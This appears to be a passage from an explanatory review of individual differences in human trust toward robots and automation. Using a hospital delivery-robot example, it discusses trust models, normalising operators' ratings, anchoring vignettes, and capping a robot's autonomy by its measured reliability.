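| 40 | every 10 trials | 45 | 0.068 |

Two of the schedules used 27 ratings. The error was lower when most of the ratings were spread over the session than when twenty of them came at the start. The hospital would therefore do better to ask Ben for an occasional rating during his shifts than to question him at length on his first day. (The errors aren't perfectly comparable, because each one leaves out the trials in the opening block.)

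It is less clear how much of this accuracy comes from personalisation. Guo and Yang didn't compare their model with a Beta model that used average parameters for everyone, or with a simple rule that a person's trust stays at the level they last reported, which could do quite well once trust has settled.

The method also needs data from earlier operators who worked with the same robot, so it can't help when the robot is new. Because 39 people were too few to show how the four parameters are correlated, Guo and Yang assumed that they vary independently. If people who start with low trust also tend to weigh failures heavily, the model will have to learn that weighting separately for each new operator who starts with low trust.

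### Predicting a person's type from a questionnaire

A questionnaire could give the hospital some information before Ben sees the robot do anything. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, tried to predict whether a person would be a Bayesian decision maker, a disbeliever or an oscillator. Their 130 participants filled in a survey covering 28 characteristics before working with the threat detector.

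Seven of the 28 characteristics differed significantly between the types. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic, expected less benefit from autonomous systems, and were less inclined to believe that automation is nearly perfect. Oscillators scored higher on extraversion, positive mood, intellect (wide interests and imagination) and "masculinity" (here, a belief in different roles for men and women). At the usual 5 per cent criterion, one or two characteristics would be expected to differ by chance.

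General propensity to trust machines was not among the seven. Disbelievers averaged 3.05 out of 5 and Bayesian decision makers 3.29, but the difference was not statistically significant. A propensity questionnaire alone would therefore have been a poor way to identify the disbelievers.

Chung and Yang used the seven characteristics to build a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of questions such as whether their neuroticism score is above a certain value. They report that the tree was 70.0 per cent accurate. But 91 of the 130 participants were Bayesian decision makers, so putting everybody in that group would also be 70.0 per cent accurate.

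The tree identified 88 per cent of disbelievers and 100 per cent of oscillators, who belong to the smaller groups. Always guessing the largest group would have identified none of them. This could help a hospital that wanted to know which supervisors might never let the robot work alone.

However, these figures are probably too optimistic. Chung and Yang set aside 26 of their 130 participants to test the tree, but an accuracy of 70.0 per cent is impossible with 26 people, because 18 correct predictions would be 69.2 per cent and 19 would be 73.1. The figures do fit the whole sample, with 91 of 130 people classified correctly, including 22 of the 25 disbelievers and all 14 oscillators. They may therefore include the 104 people used to build the tree. A tree with up to six levels of questions, and branches that can end in a single person, can fit some of the people it was built from too closely,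 which would inflate its accuracy.

Even if the figures came only from the test set, they would be imprecise. A random fifth of the sample would contain about five disbelievers and three oscillators, and the margin of error for overall accuracy would be about 18 percentage points either way. Chung and Yang also used all 130 people to choose the seven characteristics, so the test set wasn't entirely independent of the tree.

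If the figures do describe the whole sample, the tree did well with the small groups but must have classified only 55 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers correctly, putting the other 36 among the disbelievers or oscillators. About half the people it placed in those two groups would then have been Bayesian decision makers. A hospital that gave disbelievers extra training could tolerate these errors, but one that lowered their threshold would be giving the robot more autonomy with many operators who didn't need the adjustment.

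Knowing someone's type isn't enough to determine their current level of trust. Chung and Yang also fitted the Beta model to each participant, updating it after every trial. Its typical error was 0.057 for Bayesian decision makers and 0.064 for disbelievers. For oscillators, who were about one in nine participants, the error was 0.243, or about 24 points, even with a hundred ratings.

### When a personal model does worse

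Trust models can be too personalised. Williams and colleagues modelled the people who supervised their simulated swarm in three ways: with one model for each individual, one for each of their three types of operator, and one for everybody. They fitted the models to data from the first full session and tested them on the second.

Williams and colleagues compared the models by the error for the worst-predicted person. The single model for everybody did worst, as we would expect if supervisors differ. But the models for the pessimistic and optimistic types did better than the individual models. According to Williams and colleagues, the individual models had learned details of the first session that no longer applied in the second. Pooling several similar people made those details matter less.

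The comparison may favour the types because only about four people were optimistic, and the worst result among four people will usually be better than the worst among fifty. Williams and colleagues also assigned each person a type using an individual model already fitted to that person. A new supervisor would have to supply the same kind of data, unless a questionnaire could identify their type in advance.

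If people change between sessions, the hospital can't fit a model to Ben once and rely on it for years. It has to keep asking him for ratings.

### Signals from the body

Frequent trust ratings interrupt people's work, which is one reason to estimate trust from signals people give off anyway. Guo and Yang describe work by Hu, Akash and colleagues that used brain activity, measured by electroencephalography (EEG), and changes in skin conductance to classify people as trusting or distrusting a machine. Other researchers have used eye movements. Guo and Yang object that the sensors for such signals can be intrusive and sensitive to noise.

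A personal model of these signals still has to learn how they reflect that person's trust. If it learns from Ben's ratings, it will reproduce his low marks, just as Li and Zhang's estimator would. If it learns instead from periods when the machine was working well or badly, it may learn to recognise his reaction to a failure, which could as easily be surprise or annoyance as distrust.

*Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) uses body language to estimate trust. People shared a chemical task with a robot and compared pairs of settings for its movements, such as its speed and how far it stayed from them. Machine-learning models could predict their trust-related preferences from how they behaved. The researchers used SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs, to see which behaviours mattered. These behaviours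 varied between participants, so the researchers call for personalised models that weight each behaviour separately for each person.

These models learn from comparisons rather than ratings, so they can't detect the operator offset. If Anna trusts two movements at 80 and 70 while Ben trusts them at 60 and 50, both prefer the first, and the 20-point difference between Anna and Ben doesn't show up in their choices. A model trained on such choices could help the robot find the way of moving that Ben trusts most, but it couldn't determine whether his trust was above 65. To use the model in a gate, the designer would need another source for the level of trust.

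### Why accuracy about trust is not accuracy about competence

Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, built a trust model for a single participant. He guided a robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a tile around an obstacle. Software learned from these demonstrations how to score each step of the robot's own attempts, and each score updated the estimate of his trust. After each attempt, he rated his trust on a seven-point scale, and the researchers converted his ratings to percentages.

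In five test attempts, the estimates differed from his ratings by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The researchers' version of Guo and Yang's model, which counted each attempt only as a success or a failure, was off by an average of 12.3 points. That version was closer in the first two attempts but much further off in the other three. Five attempts by one participant provide little evidence of how well the method would work for other people.

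An accurate estimate of an operator's trust doesn't show whether that trust is justified. In the second attempt, the robot delivered the tile successfully, but the participant's rating corresponded to 30 per cent, and the estimate was less than one point away. With the hospital's threshold of 65, the gate would have kept the robot under supervision. The participant may have had good reason for his distrust, since the robot had scored poorly in earlier attempts.

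The scores were also personal. The software had learned them from his demonstrations, so it could have given a low score to a safe route that he wouldn't have chosen. A model like this can get better at predicting one person's trust by adopting that person's standards, but this makes its estimate a less useful measure of the robot's competence.

A personal model can help with the operator offset if the designer uses its parameters to correct for the person. Take the version of Ben who counts failures triple and whose trust in the 90 per cent reliable robot settles at 0.75. Once the hospital knows his weights, it can run the Beta model's long-run formula backwards:

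reliability = trust × wf / (trust × wf + (1 − trust) × ws)

With wf at 3 and ws at 1, this gives 2.25/2.5, or 0.9. A gate that used this figure would no longer depend on how heavily Ben weighs failures. But the hospital needed the robot's record of successes and failures to estimate his weights, so the calculation mostly gives information the hospital already had.

The personal model is more informative when Ben's rating departs from its prediction. If it predicts 75 and he gives 45 one morning, he may have noticed a fault that isn't in the record yet, or he may be in a bad mood. The prediction already accounts for his usual wariness, so the difference reflects something unusual about that day. Guo and Yang suggest that a home robot could try to regain its owner's trust when it detects an unexpected decline. At the hospital, someone should check the robot first, because the decline might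 be justified. A drop of 30 is worth looking into if the model predicts an operator's trust to within about 7 points, but for a typical oscillator it would be hard to tell from the usual swings.

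## Normalising trust scores and setting personal thresholds

A personal model can estimate Ben's trust to within a few points, but the estimate also reflects his general wariness. To keep that wariness from determining what the robot may do, the hospital has to correct his score for it or give him a personal threshold.

### Two forms of the same correction

Let T be an operator's trust, o their offset and τ the shared threshold. The hospital can subtract the offset from the score:

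T − o > τ

Or it can raise the threshold by the offset:

T > τ + o

Subtracting an operator's offset from their score has the same effect as adding it to their threshold. Anna rates her trust at 80 and has an offset of +10, while Ben rates his at 60 and has an offset of −10. Normalising gives both a score of 70, which exceeds the shared threshold of 65. With personal thresholds, Anna's 80 exceeds her threshold of 75 and Ben's 60 exceeds his of 55. The robot works alone for both operators under either method. Any correction that keeps an operator's ratings in order can likewise be replaced by a personal threshold, set at the raw rating where the corrected score crosses the shared threshold. A designer who prefers personal thresholds therefore needs the same information about each operator as one who normalises scores, and can make the same mistakes.

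A threshold can also be personal because operators have different preferences. Ben's offset lowers his threshold to 55, but if the hospital asked him, he might say that his trust would have to reach 75 before he wanted the robot working alone. The offset lowers the threshold to correct his ratings, whereas his preference would raise it. A scheme that stores only one number for Ben has to ignore either the correction or the preference.

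### Subtracting a baseline

The simplest way to estimate an offset is to ask for a rating before the operator has used the system:

change in trust = trust in this system − trust before use

If Anna rated machines in general at 70 and Ben rated them at 50, both have gained ten points from working with the robot.

*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) used this method with 60 people, who rated their trust in AI in general and then their trust in a chatbot they had tried. The average rose from 3.57 to 3.85. The method is reasonable for measuring a group's gain, but it overcorrects individuals' scores. The published figures imply that the two ratings correlated at about 0.64, and that someone who started one point above average finished only about 0.6 points above. Subtracting the full one-point difference would leave that person about 0.4 points below average. A trusting operator would then need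 a better robot than a wary operator would to get the same corrected score.

A milder correction removes only what the baseline predicts:

corrected trust = trust − b × (baseline − average baseline)

In the chatbot study, b would be about 0.6. It probably shrinks with experience, since Kohn and colleagues describe the effect of propensity as weakening as the operator builds up a history with the machine. A correction fixed on Ben's first day would gradually become too large.

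The subject of the baseline question also matters. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022), participants gave their first rating after seeing only a still picture of the robot. Subtracting that rating removes the effect of the robot's looks along with the person's disposition. But an operator who recognised the model from another hospital might base the first rating on real knowledge, and the subtraction would remove that too.

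### Adjusting for traits, age and nationality

The same formula works with any measured trait in place of the baseline. Biswas and colleagues' result for first impressions would give a b of 8.4 for propensity to trust, so the hospital would add 8.4 points to the first rating of an operator who scored one point below average on the propensity scale.

How much this helps depends on how much of the offset the trait explains. If it explains a share R² of the variance in offsets, then:

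remaining SD = original SD × √(1 − R²)

In Rovira and colleagues' study of self-driving cars, complacency and age group together explained at most about 11 per cent of the variation between people. A trait that explained 10 per cent would reduce an offset SD of 15 points to 14.2, and even one that explained half would only reduce it to 10.6.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) uses a similar measurement for the opposite purpose. Users rate four statements about robots, such as whether they can trust the system, and the average goes into a profile that helps to account for their preferences about what a robot should do without being asked. A user's disposition to trust is useful here because the aim is to find out what each person would like. It is a problem only when the score is supposed to show whether the robot is good enough.

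Correcting trust scores by age or nationality works less well than correcting them by a measured trait, because everyone in a group gets the same correction. Suppose a designer made the American and Turkish averages for general trust in Chien and colleagues' drone experiment equal by subtracting about 0.2 from every American score and adding about 0.2 to every Turkish one. If the scores were normally distributed, this would move about 43 per cent of the students further from the new shared average, because it would lower the scores of Americans who were already wary and raise those of Turkish students who were already trusting.

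### Standardising within a person

If an operator has rated several systems, the hospital can compare each rating with that operator's own average. This is called centring. Take two other supervisors, Clara and David, who rate the same two robots on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Robot with 90% reliability | Robot with 70% reliability | Own average | Centred ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 and −0.05 |
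| David | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 and −0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.65 on the raw ratings, both robots work alone for Clara and neither does for David. Subtracting each supervisor's mean rating from their ratings makes the two supervisors agree completely. A threshold of 0 then lets only the better robot work alone under either supervisor.

Standardising goes one step further and divides by the spread of the operator's ratings:

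z = (rating − own average) / own standard deviation

This also removes differences in how much of the scale people use. Researchers who evaluate machine translation often do it, because some of their judges are strict and others lenient. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated many evaluations from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators to find which methods ranked the systems the same way when repeated. They recommend z-scores only weakly, because the largest gains came in studies that broke their other recommendations. One of those was to have the same judge rate every system's version of a text. The equivalent for the hospital would be to have every supervisor rate the same robots, so that the scores would need less correction.

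Dividing by the spread can magnify noise when an operator's ratings hardly vary. Suppose Anna rates three robots at 60, 70 and 80 because she sees real differences between them, while Ben rates them at 59, 60 and 61 because his hand wobbles on the slider. Their z-scores are identical, at about −1.2, 0 and +1.2, so the gate would treat Ben's accidental differences as if they were real.

A z-score also depends on what else the operator has rated. In simulations reported in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021), adding a very good or very bad translation system could change how the others ranked. In the hospital, Ben's ratings of 60 and 50 for the 90 and 75 per cent reliable robots become z-scores of +1 and −1. If he then tries a third, much worse robot and rates it 10, the first two scores become about +0.9 and +0.5. With a threshold of 0, the 75 per cent reliable robot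 is now allowed to work alone, although the robot and Ben's opinion of it are unchanged.

Centring has this weakness too. Both methods compare a robot with the operator's other robots instead of testing whether it is good enough, so if every robot on a ward were poor, the least bad would still pass.

Neither method can correct an error that all the raters share. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), standardising the scores changed which system ranked first when judges could hear the translations as well as read them. But the human translation, which should have ranked first, ranked last on standardised scores, whether or not judges could hear the translations.

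### Why one robot per operator isn't enough

Now suppose Clara has worked only with the 90 per cent reliable robot and David only with the other. The hospital has two ratings, 0.80 and 0.30. The table shows that 0.10 of this difference comes from the robots and 0.40 from the supervisors, but the hospital can't work that out. It would have the same ratings if the supervisors were identical and the robots deserved ratings 0.50 apart, or if the robots were identical and the supervisors differed by 0.50.

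Statisticians call this an identification problem. In the model

rating = level of the robot + operator offset

we can add any amount to David's offset and take it away from his robot's level without changing the rating that the model predicts. A thousand more ratings from the same two pairs would measure the 0.50 more precisely and still not divide it. Centring would make matters worse, because each supervisor's average is now their rating of one robot, and both centred ratings are 0.

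The experimental design in *Trust-UBA* (Gauder, Riera and colleagues, 2020) avoided the problem. Volunteers in Argentina answered factual questions with the help of a voice assistant. One version made no mistakes and the other got a third of its answers wrong. The researchers told people in advance how other users had supposedly rated each version. Of the 160 volunteers, 52 used only one version. The researchers normalised each person's scores and tested the effect on trust with 106 people who had used both versions. Only a few of them trusted the worse assistant more. Centring the scores of someone who used only one version would have given an average of zero, whichever version it was.

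If David also rates Clara's robot, and gives it 0.40 where she gave it 0.80, the hospital learns that 0.40 of the gap in their scores comes from a difference between the supervisors. A shared robot is enough to compare operators with each other. To tell which of them is right about the robot, or whether the whole staff trusts machines too much, the hospital also needs to know how reliable the robot is.

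### Reference systems

A reference system is one that every operator rates and whose reliability the hospital has measured separately. It could be a set of recorded deliveries, so that wary and trusting supervisors see the same successes and failures. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, describe a similar tool, a calibration set of translations that several judges all score from 0 to 100. They found that judges used the scale very differently even for translations of the same quality.

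An operator's offset is then how far their rating of the reference system lies from the average operator's. As a personal model does with a newcomer's first ratings, the hospital should count only part of the difference:

estimated offset = w × (operator's average reference rating − average operator's)

w = offset variance / (offset variance + noise variance / n)

Here n is the number of reference ratings. The weight w is called a shrinkage weight because it shrinks the estimate towards zero, the offset of an average operator. Suppose that offsets have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the noise in a single rating has one of 0.10. If Ben rates the reference systems 0.20 below average:

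| Reference ratings | Weight | Ben's estimated offset | Remaining uncertainty (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | −0.14 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.18 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.95 | −0.19 | 0.03 |

Four ratings remove most of the uncertainty if the noise is that small, but it may be larger. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people moved a trust slider from 0 to 100 while a robot stowed objects. When they adjusted it for a robot that never failed, their trust rose by 16.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 32.1. Some of that spread must reflect real changes in trust and differences between people. But if the noise in a rating had a standard deviation of 0.20 on the hospital's scale, the weight would be only 0.36 after one rating and 0.69 after four. Participants in that experiment mostly waited until the last of four attempts to rate the robot,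 so the hospital might get steadier ratings by asking after a run of deliveries.

A single reference system can't correct differences in slope, as the hospital found when it adjusted the ratings of a very sensitive Anna and a less sensitive Ben and so let the worse robot work alone under Ben. With two reference systems of reliability r₁ and r₂, which the operator rates at T₁ and T₂, we can convert any later rating T into the reliability it implies:

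implied reliability = r₁ + (r₂ − r₁) × (T − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁)

In that example, Anna rated the 75 and 90 per cent reliable robots at 50 and 80, while Ben rated them at 56 and 60. If Anna rates a new robot at 65 and Ben rates it at 58, the formula converts both ratings to 82.5 per cent. But an error of two points in Ben's rating would change his result by 7.5 percentage points, while the same error in Anna's would change hers by one. When an operator's ratings barely change with reliability, they contain little information about the robot, and rescaling can't add any.

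### Rating described cases

A short written description takes less time than demonstrating a reference system. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed anchoring vignettes, a method for surveys in which people understand the same question differently. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them. Respondents then answered the same question about five invented people who lacked clean water, from Alison, whose candidate was about to win an election, to Moses, who couldn't vote and suffered in silence.

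In their raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexican respondents, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office. The order reversed when King and colleagues ranked each person's self-rating against that person's ratings of the characters in the vignettes. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, one of those characters.

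The hospital could describe one robot that got 70 of its last 100 deliveries right and another that got 95 right, then ask how much each supervisor would trust them:

| | Robot with 70 correct | Robot with 95 correct | The hospital's robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 65 | 90 | 80 |
| Ben | 30 | 55 | 60 |

Anna places the hospital's robot between the two described ones and Ben places it above both. Compared with their own standards, Ben trusts the robot more than Anna does, although his rating is 20 points lower. A formula that King and colleagues give for a simplified case puts numbers on this:

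position = (rating − lower vignette) / (higher vignette − lower vignette)

On a scale where the vignettes mark 0 and 1, Anna's position is 0.6 and Ben's is 1.2. The calculation is the same as for two reference systems.

The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the thing being measured (response consistency), and that they all understand a vignette as describing the same level (vignette equivalence). In King and colleagues' survey, Moses has the same amount of say whoever is answering, so different answers about him show different uses of the scale. With trust, however, Ben may give the described robot a low rating because he marks harshly or because he really would trust it less, and the correction removes both effects. To isolate his use of the scale, the hospital would have to describe a supervisor instead, for example Maria, who lets her robot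 work alone on every ward and never checks it, and ask how much Maria trusts it. Describing a robot suits a gate that should depend on the robot's competence, while describing a supervisor suits one that should depend on how much Ben trusts the robot.

Health researchers have tested both assumptions, with mixed results. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* studied older people in eight countries in Africa and Asia and found that both assumptions failed between countries, with age, sex and education accounting for the differences, although vignette equivalence held within some countries. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* reports encouraging results for response consistency but substantial violations of equivalence across countries and social groups. *Correcting bias in self-rated quality of life* reports more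 favourable results from a survey of 846 people in Sydney, in which only 1.4 per cent of the vignette ratings were in the wrong order and another 12.6 per cent were tied. But people can agree on the order of the vignettes while disagreeing about the levels they describe.

Personality may also affect how people read a vignette, as *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* warns. A wary supervisor might suspect that a robot with 95 correct deliveries had been given the easy ones. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* used general descriptions of health because earlier work suggested that people's interpretations differ more when a vignette names a disease. Similarly, a vignette about a robot that lost some insulin might alarm a pharmacist more than a porter. Written vignettes also make surveys longer, and *Improving Anchoring Vignette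 Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tried pictures instead. The hospital could show short films of deliveries, which would be close to using a reference system.

### When low trust is justified

All these corrections assume that an operator's offset contains no information about the robot. Riley and colleagues likewise point out that giving all translation judges the same average makes sense only if we trust them equally. They also tested a version that gives more weight to judges who find more errors, reasoning that experts often overlook real errors but seldom report false ones.

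Suppose Ben knows from his work as a pharmacist that the reference robot's scanner confuses similar packages. He rates the robot at 60 when the average operator gives it 70, so the hospital records an offset of −10 for him. When a new robot arrives with the same scanner, Ben gives it 60 too. The correction raises his rating to 70, which removes his warning and opens the gate. If the reference robot had used a different scanner, Ben would have given it the average rating of 70, his offset would have been zero, and his 60 for the new robot would have kept the gate closed. The hospital should therefore choose reference systems that don't share the weaknesses of the robots it wants to assess.

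Adding a constant to an operator's trust scores can cancel out his overall opinion of the robot, but it preserves the differences between his scores for different jobs. When the knowledgeable Ben rated his trust before each delivery, he gave 66 for routine deliveries and 36 for easily confused drugs. Adding ten points makes these 76 and 46, so with a threshold of 65 the robot would still have to ask him about the easily confused drugs.

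### Capping autonomy by reliability

*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, points out that an anchor can also come from outside the survey, as when researchers check what people say about voting against public records. The hospital has such a record in its log of deliveries, and it can use this to limit autonomy directly:

the robot works alone only if trust > τ and measured reliability ≥ cap

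With graded autonomy, the robot gets whichever is lower, the level that trust would allow or the level that its reliability would allow. Suppose the hospital keeps its original threshold of 65 for uncorrected ratings and adds a cap of 85 per cent:

| | Robot with 90% reliability | Robot with 75% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, trust alone | acts alone | acts alone |
| Anna, with the cap | acts alone | asks first |
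| Ben, trust alone | asks first | asks first |
| Ben, with the cap | asks first | asks first |

The cap stops Anna from giving the worse robot too much autonomy. But a cap can only reduce autonomy, so Ben still gives the better robot too little.

A default can deal with the second problem. A robot that meets the cap starts out working alone, and the operator may decline. The better robot then works alone for Ben unless he objects, and the scheme no longer needs to estimate his trust. In the earlier example of many operators, the gate opened for 37 per cent of them with a 70 per cent reliable robot and for 63 per cent with a 90 per cent reliable one. A cap between those two reliabilities changes the figures to 0 and 63. If the better robot works alone by default and a third of the other 37 per cent of operators decline, the figures become 0 and 88. Disposition then affects the allocation only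 through the operators who decline.

Being able to refuse may itself make people more comfortable. In *Do it my way!* (2023), 15 people each did six trials with a robot that gave them different amounts of control. Their trust averaged 2.37 when they had no control, 3.30 when they could stop the robot and 3.47 when they had finer control, so most of the gain came from the option to stop. The study is small and doesn't show how many people would leave a default in place.

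The cap works well only if the robot's reliability is measured accurately. If a robot makes 90 correct deliveries out of 100, its true reliability could be anywhere from about 83 to 94 per cent, so a robot that should be held below a cap of 85 could pass it by luck. With 270 correct out of 300, the range would be about 86 to 93 per cent.

An overall figure can also hide a weakness. If the hospital applied the cap separately to routine deliveries and to those with easily confused drugs, the robot would work alone on the first and ask about the second, as it did under the knowledgeable Ben's ratings. But someone, probably Ben, would have to think of dividing the log that way. A new fault also takes time to show up in the log, which is another reason to let operators decline.

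### Unease as a reason for less autonomy

One could reply that the hospital shouldn't try so hard to overcome Ben's reluctance, because the robot may achieve less if he keeps interrupting it than if it asks him.

Mangalindan and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They estimated that on difficult objects, where their robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time, supervisors with high trust let it try in 94 per cent of cases and those with low trust in only 43 per cent. Under the study's scoring, trying a difficult object without help was worthwhile only if the chance that the supervisor would allow it was above 80 per cent, so with a distrustful supervisor the robot did better to ask for help. On easy objects, even distrustful supervisors let it try 97 per cent of the time, and it never needed to ask.

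The same figures show when unease should count. If b is the probability that the supervisor's trust is high, the chance that they let the robot try a difficult object is:

0.43 + 0.51 × b

If each object is considered separately, this chance exceeds the required 80 per cent when b is above about 0.73. Mangalindan and colleagues' planner computed the same threshold, which they used for everyone because they had fitted the model to all their participants together. For a supervisor who let the robot try 70 per cent of the time even when trust was low, the threshold would be only 0.42. A personal threshold like this depends on how a person acts when their trust is low, so it can be set without estimating how their ratings compare with anyone else's.

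In a test with 18 people, teams had a median score of 84 when the robot used this policy and 69 when it never asked. Luck probably contributed to the gap, because at these success rates a robot that tried everything and was never interrupted would average about 81.

Giving way to an operator's unease can also keep their trust low. In Mangalindan and colleagues' model, low trust became high after 64 per cent of successes with difficult objects, but after only 13 per cent of requests for help with them. Both estimates are imprecise, but if they are roughly right, a robot that always asks Ben for help may do as well as it can on today's shift while doing little to raise his trust.

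The argument can justify only reducing autonomy, so it fits a rule that lets operators lower the robot's autonomy below the cap but never raise it above it.

### Sheridan's proposals for design

Sheridan (2019) approaches the problem through the design of the machine in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, a concept paper without data. He does not propose a way to normalise scores, a trust threshold or a reliability cap.

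He first proposes asking the expected users of a particular kind of automation, such as airline pilots or anaesthetists, which of its qualities matter most to their trust. He lists thirteen, including reliability, usefulness, how well users can understand the machine, and whether it indicates what it will do next. At the hospital, such a survey might show that Ben's low ratings come mainly from not knowing which way the robot is about to turn. A screen showing the planned route might help with that, but an offset or a cap would not.

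Sheridan also suggests that automation should record how each person uses it and adapt. If a driver keeps running the tank nearly dry, the car could switch on the fuel warning earlier, a personal threshold that works against the driver's habit. He would also let the machine constrain people to prevent misuse, as some aircraft already do when they block manoeuvres likely to cause a stall. Like a reliability cap, these limits apply whatever the pilot's disposition, but they restrict the pilot's commands, whereas a cap restricts what the machine does by itself. Sheridan leaves open whether the machine should explain such interventions, though he notes research suggesting that users prefer to know the reasons.

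One quality on his list, that automation should remember each user's style of supervision and conform to it, could undo the benefit of a default. If the hospital's robot did this with Ben, it might stop offering to work alone after he had declined a few times, and his wariness would again determine how much it could do. The hospital could prevent this by restoring the default at the start of every shift, so that Ben would have to decline again if he still wanted to.
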